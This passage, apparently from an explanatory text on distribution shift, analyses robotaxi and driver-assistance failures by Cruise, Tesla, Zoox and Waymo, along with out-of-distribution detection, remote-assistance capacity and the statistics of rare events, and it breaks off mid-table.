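Exponent concluded that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The other car was one car length ahead in the next lane. At 18.6 mph, a car covers 15 feet in just over half a second, which leaves little time to react. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second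 before hitting the pedestrian.

The dragging had a separate cause. According to Fox Business, Exponent found that the system had failed to locate the woman and had incorrectly identified both the part of the car that hit her and the car's position. Because of these errors, the car moved towards the side of the road instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor knock, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is very dangerous if someone is under the car. A rule for choosing between stopping and pulling over therefore needs accurate information about the impact, and here that information was wrong. The rule also allowed the car to move when the system had just lost track of a person.

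Exponent's explanation is an inference from a detailed technical investigation, though Cruise paid for it. People thrown under a car by another vehicle must be extremely rare in any training data, and this may be why the system lost track of the woman. But nobody has shown publicly that a learned component misread the impact, so the link to missing training examples is conjecture. The decision to move is better evidence of a wrong design assumption, that the system would have enough information after a collision to tell when moving was safe.

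### What the companies changed

In September 2016, Tesla released a version of Autopilot that warned drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after two minutes if there was no vehicle ahead and three minutes if there was. Previously, the wait could be as long as five minutes. After three warnings, Autosteer switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. These changes addressed supervision, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019, a partly automated Tesla Model 3 and an articulated lorry collided at a junction in Delray Beach, Florida, killing one person, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

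Uber changed the rules that had failed in Tempe. Its system now kept an object's motion history when the object's label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and braked in an emergency without the one-second pause, even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking active, put a second person back in each car, and monitored whether the driver was watching the road. It resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

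Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path and braked in time. This supports the view that the software could have prevented the crash, but Uber ran the test itself. It also changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from better rules and how much from better classification.

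California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise's own statement on the investigation, one reason the state gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Cruise paused all its driving, including cars with people at the wheel, while it reviewed its systems. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Making the cars safer after a collision also required engineers to improve the system's ability to locate a person under the car, or to write a rule that kept the car still whenever someone might be there. Such a rule would need no training examples of this kind of accident.

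## Driving systems that misjudged their own limits

Cruise's robotaxi moved off after a collision although it had lost track of the woman trapped underneath it. No driving system can handle every situation, but one can still be reasonably safe if it recognises the situations it can't handle. That takes four steps:

1. Detect that conditions exceed the system's ability.
2. Warn the driver early enough to take over or, in a car without a driver, pass control to a safety routine.
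3. Respond safely, for example by slowing down, stopping or turning back.
4. Have a fallback, such as an attentive driver or a remote support team, with enough capacity for every car that needs it.

All four have failed on public roads. The first is the most closely tied to distribution shift, because a program fitted to examples has no built-in way to detect when a new input is unlike them.

### How a program can flag an unfamiliar input

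Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence. A neural network that sorts objects into k classes computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_k))

If a network scores an image 2 for vehicle, 1.5 for pedestrian and 1 for bicycle, the highest probability is 51%, so a detector that flags anything below 70% would flag the image. The method assumes that the highest probability will be low for things that were not in the network's training data.

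A network often gives a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a cloud of smoke scores −2 for "vehicle" and −6 and −7 for the other two classes. These low scores indicate little sign of any class, but the formula that converts them to probabilities depends only on the differences between them, so it gives "vehicle" a probability of 98%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, with no option for "none of these". If the training data contained no smoke, nothing in training penalised the network for a confident answer about it.

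A second method ignores the answer and looks at the network's features, the list of numbers h₁, h₂, … that it computes from an image just before it scores the classes. For each class, engineers record the average μ and standard deviation σ of every feature over the training images. The distance of a new image from that class is then

d = √( [(h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁]² + [(h₂ − μ₂)/σ₂]² + … )

and the detector flags an image that is far from every class. Dividing by σ matters because features vary by different amounts. A difference of 10 is unremarkable in a feature with a standard deviation of 10, but very strange in one with a standard deviation of 1. A fuller version, the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for features that tend to rise and fall together.

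This would catch the smoke if its features were unusual, even if the network were 98% confident. But training shapes the features to separate vehicles from pedestrians and bicycles, and the network may discard anything that does not help with that. If it discards the haze, a smoky road will have nearly the same features as a clear, empty one.

OpenOOD is a benchmark that runs many detectors of unfamiliar inputs on the same collections of images. No method was best on every task, and inputs resembling the training data were harder to detect than obviously different ones. Such tests mostly use photographs of new kinds of object. A foggy road poses a different problem, because the car ahead is a familiar object that the camera can barely see.

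A detector that flags unusual inputs may also fail to identify the classifier's errors. It may flag a bright pink lorry that the classifier recognises easily, and pass a washed-out image in which the classifier has missed a car. As with gun detectors, a threshold strict enough to catch most real problems can also cause frequent false alarms, which drivers would soon learn to ignore.

The regulatory filings on Tesla, Zoox and Waymo do not show which method each company uses to recognise conditions its system cannot handle. Instead of using either method, a company could train a classifier on labelled pictures of fog and glare, with "poor visibility" as one more class. This should work better on familiar kinds of bad weather, but the original problem remains, since the classifier may not recognise kinds missing from its own training data.

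### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Tesla driver assistance system that can steer, brake and follow a route, including on city streets. The driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and alert the driver. The US regulator NHTSA calls this software a degradation detection system.

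NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after finding four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine such crashes, still with one death.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, reports that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

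A late alert may be no better than none. Suppose that a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 60 mph, or 26.8 metres per second, and that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The distance the car needs to stop is

26.8 × 1.5 + 26.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 40 + 51 = 91 metres

which it covers in 3.4 seconds at its original speed. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car hits the other vehicle before the driver has even reacted. A driver who trusts the system may take longer than 1.5 seconds, because they first have to work out what is wrong.

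On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA also began examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

### What Tesla has said and what NHTSA has asked

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated software.

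In April 2025 Tesla said that it had made a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", that eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. This could help if the raw signal from the camera sensor contains detail that the usual image processing discards. It could not restore detail that the sensor never recorded, for instance because direct sunlight had driven it to its maximum reading. Removing glare also would not necessarily help with dust or fog, which block and scatter light before it reaches the camera.

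In July 2026, NHTSA asked for test results on this feature in a 24-question letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It also asked about an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has not published the document's contents. Radar detects objects through fog and dust much better than a camera does, but nobody has published a comparison of the same software with and without radar in those conditions, so whether it would have prevented any of the nine crashes is conjecture. At Williston, a Tesla with both radar and cameras failed to respond to a trailer in clear weather.

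In the letter, NHTSA also asked how many training, validation and test examples Tesla had used for two parts of the detection software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how many of those examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the classification thresholds and the numbers of correct and incorrect detections. The questions imply that both parts are learned. Covariate shift would be a plausible explanation for the missed detections if Tesla had trained these parts on very few foggy scenes, but if it had used plenty, the threshold or the cameras themselves would be more likely causes.

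Tesla may well have plenty of footage of low sun. In a public statement quoted by NHTSA, the company said that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so its cars must often meet such conditions. But someone also has to find and label those scenes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine crashes is probably incomplete.

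According to the letter, Tesla also changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any studies of the effect on safety. Frequent false warnings are one possible reason, and the agency separately asked what Tesla had done to reduce needless braking in poor visibility. But without a chime, a driver who is not looking at the screen can miss the alert even when the software has correctly detected the problem.

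Tesla's public statements may also have affected how ready drivers were to take over. According to NHTSA, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also wrote from its own account that the system could drive in whiteout conditions. In a footnote on its website, the company says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement matched what the system could do or implied that it could do more.

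Tesla has kept most of its defence private. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA not to release its data on eight incidents, arguing that the data would reveal how its software works and cause it substantial competitive harm. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us". Answers to the questions about training data were still due on 12 August.

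NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing in October 2026. The regulator inferred from individual crashes that FSD failed to recognise poor visibility. This inference is fairly strong because it draws on Tesla's own data, but it does not show that FSD crashes more often in fog than human drivers do. That comparison would require knowing how far cars drive in fog with and without the system. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility.

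The same article reports that on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, and nothing yet links the crash to poor visibility. If his account is true, the crash illustrates how much the design relies on the driver, who in this case was not awake to take over.

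In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of drivers. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions and better handling of speed in bad weather, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla did not break the figure down by conditions, so it is not evidence that the car now recognises glare or fog in time. Tesla also says that driver monitoring works better with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles. The less strict monitoring could make it harder to ensure that a driver is ready when a warning comes.

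### Smoke at a fire in Las Vegas

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, runs robotaxis that have no driver to warn, so the car itself has to detect a problem and respond. On 20 June 2026, one drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The car was empty, and nobody was hurt.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) gives Zoox's own account of what happened. The smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones. The car entered the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote Zoox employee. Firefighters or other responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

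The car stopped, and the remote employee got it out. But the system had already failed by not treating the smoke as a reason to stay away, so it reacted only once it was inside the scene. Smoke is dangerous to a driving system because it blocks the sensors and often means that people, hoses and fire engines are nearby. A system that merely filtered out the smoke as noise would lose the warning about what might be nearby.

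Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis in July, saying the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company had already installed an update on 15 July, which it said improved an existing ability to detect smoke. Zoox also strengthened its measures to keep cars away from active fires. The recall report leaves the cause blank. Zoox may have had too few examples of smoke in its training data, or the system may have depended on cones to recognise an emergency scene, but both explanations are conjecture.

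Zoox said it had found no similar events. One event in a fleet of 105 cars is weak evidence of how often the software would have failed, because that depends on how often the cars came near heavy smoke. Other companies' cars have had similar trouble. A week before the recall, the head of NHTSA warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). According to The Next Web, the problems he described included failures to recognise smoke and flares.

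### A Waymo car that detected a flood and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The water was too deep, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The system recognised the hazard but failed at the third step, the response, so better out-of-distribution detection would not have helped.

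Waymo has not published the rule its cars follow, but a simple model shows how a system could end up slowing without stopping. Let p be the estimated probability that the water is too deep, F the harm from driving into deep water, and S the harm from stopping for a shallow puddle. Stopping is the better choice if

p × F > (1 − p) × S, which means p > S / (S + F)

If a needless stop is a tenth as harmful as entering deep water, the car should stop whenever it estimates the probability of deep water at above 9%. On a faster road, a sudden stop is more likely to cause a rear-end crash. If this makes a needless stop half as harmful as entering deep water, the threshold rises to 33%. A car that estimates the probability at 20% would stop on the slower road but continue on the faster one.

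The model fits the defect Waymo reported, in which its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on *higher-speed* roads. But other explanations fit too, including a hand-written rule to slow down for water. The model also leaves out a third option, which is to slow early and gradually, then stop at the water's edge. This could reduce the risk of being hit from behind, which makes driving into the water harder to justify.

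Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when they could operate, so that they were less likely to meet a flood on a fast road. This is a sensible stopgap because the car does not have to judge the depth of water. However, Waymo must predict where flooding is likely, and cars outside the restricted areas could still meet an unexpected flood.

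The permanent fix for software that may let vehicles drive onto flooded roads was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). A recall does not guarantee that a fix will work. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing an earlier Waymo update because cars had continued to pass stopped school buses, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026).

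### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

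Each car did roughly what its designers intended when it detected an unusual situation, stopped and asked for help. The fallback failed because it ran out of capacity, which can happen quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff, each of whom can answer one request a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request every 200 minutes of driving, so the staff receive about five a minute and can easily keep up.

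Now suppose that a power cut makes each car send a request after every 20 minutes of driving. The staff receive 50 requests a minute and can answer 20, so the queue initially grows by 30 cars a minute. Growth slows as more cars get stuck, because a stationary car sends no new requests. If q cars are waiting, the queue stops growing when

(1,000 − q) / 20 = 20

which gives q = 600. More than half the fleet is standing still, and each car waits about 30 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give. Hiring 20 more staff would cut the number of stuck cars to 200. So would halving how often the cars ask. These figures are invented, but the basic problem is real: a team that is large enough for separate incidents can be far too small when one event affects the whole fleet.

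Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to remote staff. It said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was smaller, and that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers may not be taking turns properly. Whether the change is safer overall depends on how often remote staff had been stopping cars from making mistakes.

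The link between the power cut and the backlog is inferred from Waymo's own account, but there is little reason to doubt it. The incident is a clear example of covariate shift without any out-of-distribution inputs. Dark traffic lights were already familiar, the cars had instructions for them, and the right way to cross the junction had not changed. Only the number of dark lights the fleet met in one evening had changed. A detector that scores one image at a time would not have flagged any of them as new, so detecting this kind of change requires checking many inputs together.

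## Robotaxi fixes that did not hold

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo set out to change how its cars handle junctions where the traffic lights are out. The company owns its fleet and can update every car within weeks, so one good repair can remove a fault from all of them. But its cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes and passing stopped school buses after it had reported repairs for both problems. Waymo filed safety recalls with NHTSA in each case, but these were mostly software updates, so the cars could stay in service.

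### Thirteen incidents in closed lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that the company expected unusual situations on freeways to differ from those on city streets. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, said that construction and police activity could differ, and that collisions at freeway speeds would be more severe.

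Waymo's first recall filing on closed lanes, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 incidents the following spring:

| Date | Place | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |

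After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. The Bay Area incidents followed within a month. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo that May, told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

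Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June it installed software that was better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. The software also slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone, and improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Separately, Waymo took steps to keep cars out of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that entered one.

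Most of the software changes, such as slowing down and giving construction zones more weight, work only if the car detects a possible construction zone. Advance information about closures avoids this weakness, but only for closures that the road authority has planned and Waymo knows about.

### The return to freeways

According to the filing, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers. In August, Waymo expanded its California service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

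*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing lists 11 more incidents, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited three cars that entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the DMV dated this to 5 November, so the three incidents on 9 November appear to be separate.

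On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a police "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars make a traffic break by zigzagging slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back while crews clear the road. Several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected a possible construction zone. It may not have helped here because a traffic break may have no cones or signs, only moving police cars.

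On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents had happened after Waymo took corrective action for those in May. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo could continue to operate on California's city streets because rules adopted in April allowed the DMV to impose such targeted restrictions.

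Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no software remedy yet, so it continued the freeway suspension. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents the failure while the suspension lasts, but it can make trips longer and more expensive.

### Missed closures and wrongly ranked hazards

Waymo left the "cause" field blank in the June filing. In describing the defect, it said the system failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

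A simple model shows how either fault could send a car into a closed lane. Suppose there is a hazard ahead, and the system estimates the expected harm of staying in its lane as 10. It also estimates a probability p that the next lane is closed, and assigns a harm C to driving in a closed lane. It changes lanes if p × C is less than 10.

| Situation | p | C | p × C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
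| Closure recognised, harm rated correctly | 0.95 | 100 | 95 | Stay |
| Closure missed | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Enter closed lane |
| Closure recognised, harm rated too low | 0.95 | 8 | 7.6 | Enter closed lane |

A witness could not tell the second case from the third, but someone with the car's log could. More training examples of closed lanes might correct a missed closure, but they would do little for a car that recognises the closure, because the fault there is in the value of C. Waymo has not said whether an engineer set that value by hand or the system learned it from examples of driving.

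The Phoenix incidents fit a shortage of training data best because, according to the filing, the cars did not recognise the closures. Freeway service there was only five months old, and freeway closures can look different from those on city streets, so covariate shift is plausible. Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its training data contained, so this remains conjecture. A lorry could also have hidden a sign, or the system could have relied on a map that showed the ramp as open.

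Even less is public about the autumn incidents. Waymo attributed them to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. They may have had the same cause as the spring incidents, which would mean the June repair was inadequate, or a different cause that the repair was not meant to address.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

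Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's filing on its cars' failure to do this, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the failure to software released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars have a feature meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the release, a car yielding to a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

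The feature had been in the software before, but it caused this behaviour only with the new prediction method. The input to the feature had changed, even though the buses and the roads were the same. Similarly, a software upgrade on Scottish X-ray machines changed the images that a breast-screening program received. A change to one part of a system can therefore act as a distribution shift for another part.

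A lack of school buses in the training data does not seem a likely cause, because the cars had already stopped or begun to stop, which suggests that they recognised the bus and its signals. According to the filing, the system wrongly prioritised clearing the way over staying still. The filing does not specify whether engineers wrote that priority by hand. The link to the August release is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because Waymo had the cars' data and knew what it had changed.

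In the first known incident, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that gave higher priority to staying stopped for the bus. By then its cars had received 12 citations related to the fault but had caused no collisions. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December.

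One widely reported incident, in Atlanta that September, apparently had a different cause. NHTSA wrote that the car came from a side street to the right of the bus and passed in front of it. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from that angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. Reordering the car's priorities would not help if it cannot detect the signals. It would need another rule, such as assuming that children might be leaving any stationary school bus.

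### Incidents after the school bus repair

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the November updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not include the rates.

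CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the school district in Austin, Texas, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the company said it had fixed the problem. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating nearby while children were getting on and off buses, and said that Waymo refused. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating another incident, from January 2026, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

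In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

These incidents show that the update did not end the violations. Most came after the repair, but that does not mean violations became more frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair, and the inquiry came nearly 12 months after it. At a constant rate, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the repair. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next 12, 60% would have come after the repair, even though the monthly number fell from 10 to 2.5. A proper comparison would also allow for school holidays and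 for changes in how much the cars drove near schools.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is some evidence that later changes helped, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. NHTSA is still investigating what caused the later incidents. If they resemble the one in Atlanta, the November update may have worked as designed but left a different fault in place.

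### An instruction lost when the officer disappeared from view

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, after a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which describes the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

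The car had recognised the officer's signal, since it stopped. The failure was one of memory, because the instruction ceased to count once the officer was out of sight. Compare two possible rules:

- Go if the junction is clear and no officer is signalling you to stop.
- After a signal to stop, go only when an officer signals you to go.

The first rule uses only what the car can see at that moment and would produce this crash. The second requires the system to store the last instruction. Uber's test car in Arizona had a related fault, because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

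Training on more pictures of police officers would not correct this fault. When the car moved off, the junction looked clear and no officer was visible, and in most such scenes moving off is right. A learned component could get the answer right only if its input included the preceding seconds and its training data included sequences in which an officer disappears from view. It is not publicly known whether the part that failed was learned, so any link to training data is conjecture.

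A car that stores the instruction would wait indefinitely if the officer left without waving it on, unless another rule released it or a remote worker intervened. Waymo began installing its own update in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

### Why a repair may not carry over

After an incident, engineers can run the repaired software on a recording of what the car encountered and on variations of it, such as the same cones with heavier traffic. If the software now handles them correctly, they know the repair works on scenes like the original. But the next closure may have different signs, a different gap between the cones, or a parked lorry where the first had none.

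The 13 spring incidents probably provided fewer than 13 distinct examples. They happened on only three days, and all the cars had the same driving system, so a layout that misled one car was likely to mislead the next. If several cars entered the same closure, their recordings are nearly repeats of one example.

Meanwhile, Waymo was expanding its service. In November 2025 the California DMV extended its permit to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). By November 2026 its freeway service had also reached Miami and Austin. A repair that worked perfectly on the original roads might fail on others, because Q, the distribution of scenes in use, had changed since the tests.

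New territory cannot be the whole explanation, because the Burlingame incidents took place in the Bay Area, where seven cars had entered closed lanes in May. Construction crews move cones and vehicles as the work proceeds, so even a familiar road can look different each night.

Later updates can also undo a repair. The school bus fault appeared when a new prediction method changed the effect of an older feature that had not caused the problem before. To guard against this, a company has to repeat its old tests with every release. Waymo has not said whether other software changes after June affected how its cars handled closures.

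### Rare scenes in a large fleet

Waymo says that it provides over half a million trips a week. A scene that comes up once in a million trips will therefore occur about

500,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 times a week

or once every two weeks. At 50,000 trips a week, the same scene would come up about once every 20 weeks. A taxi driver who makes 5,000 trips a year would meet it once in 200 years. There are also many kinds of rare scene. If there were 1,000 kinds, each this rare, the fleet would meet about 500 such scenes a week.

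A period without failures is weaker evidence than it may seem. The 3/n limit that applied to gun detectors applies here too, with n now the number of independent encounters with closed lanes. It is the failure rate p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The autumn incidents that Waymo reported began on 1 October, about nine weeks after its cars returned to freeways in Phoenix. Suppose the cars passed 600 different closures in those weeks without a failure. Their true failure rate could still be as high as 3/600, or one in 200. At that rate, 2,000 closures over the next six weeks would produce about ten failures. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars met, but a repair that never worked well enough could seem to hold for two months in this way.

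Waiting for enough evidence is impractical for very rare scenes. To show a failure rate below 1%, the fleet would need about 300 encounters without a failure. With one encounter per million trips, that takes 300 million trips, or more than 11 years at half a million trips a week. A company therefore has to stage such scenes on a test track or simulate them, and the reliability of the results depends on how closely those scenes resemble real ones.

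### Waymo's crash record

Waymo described the November recalls as "standard steps" to refine its technology as it expands to more complex driving environments, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo also argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. In late 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. Rivers gives a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

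NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI backed Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. A more recent analysis of federal data, in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, though this does not by itself show how Waymo compares with human drivers. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

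The figures from 2025 also provide little evidence about freeways. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by that July, four months before it opened its freeway service to the public. The figures therefore come mostly from city streets, where Waymo still operates.

A low average can hide a high crash rate in one kind of scene if that scene is rare enough. Suppose that human drivers crash at the same rate everywhere. A robotaxi has 5% of that rate in ordinary driving, but 50 times the human rate in closed lanes and similar scenes, which make up one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate, as a share of the human rate, is

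0.9999 × 5% + 0.0001 × 5,000% ≈ 5.5%

A robotaxi company could truthfully report, to use an invented figure, about 94% fewer crashes than human drivers even if its cars were far more dangerous to construction workers than an ordinary driver is. Nobody has published a crash rate for Waymo's cars in closed lanes.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous events that end without a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, so they add miles to its record but no crashes. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to almost one in four such incidents.

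## How to tell whether a changed setting caused the failure

Waymo's engineers traced their cars' school bus violations to a software release because they had the cars' data and knew what they had changed. Someone who only saw a robotaxi drive past a school bus might have blamed a lack of school buses in the training data. The conditions of use always differ from training in some way, so distribution shift is an easy explanation to suggest. To show that a particular difference caused a failure, investigators need evidence that the system would have done better without it.

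### Rival explanations

At least six other explanations can fit a failure in use:

| Explanation | Evidence that favours it over distribution shift |
|---|---|
| The model was poor from the start | It makes about as many errors on new examples from the original source |
| Biased labels | It agrees with the labels in its training data, but those labels disagree with a better measure of the truth |
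| A software fault | The errors disappear when engineers correct the data that reach the model |
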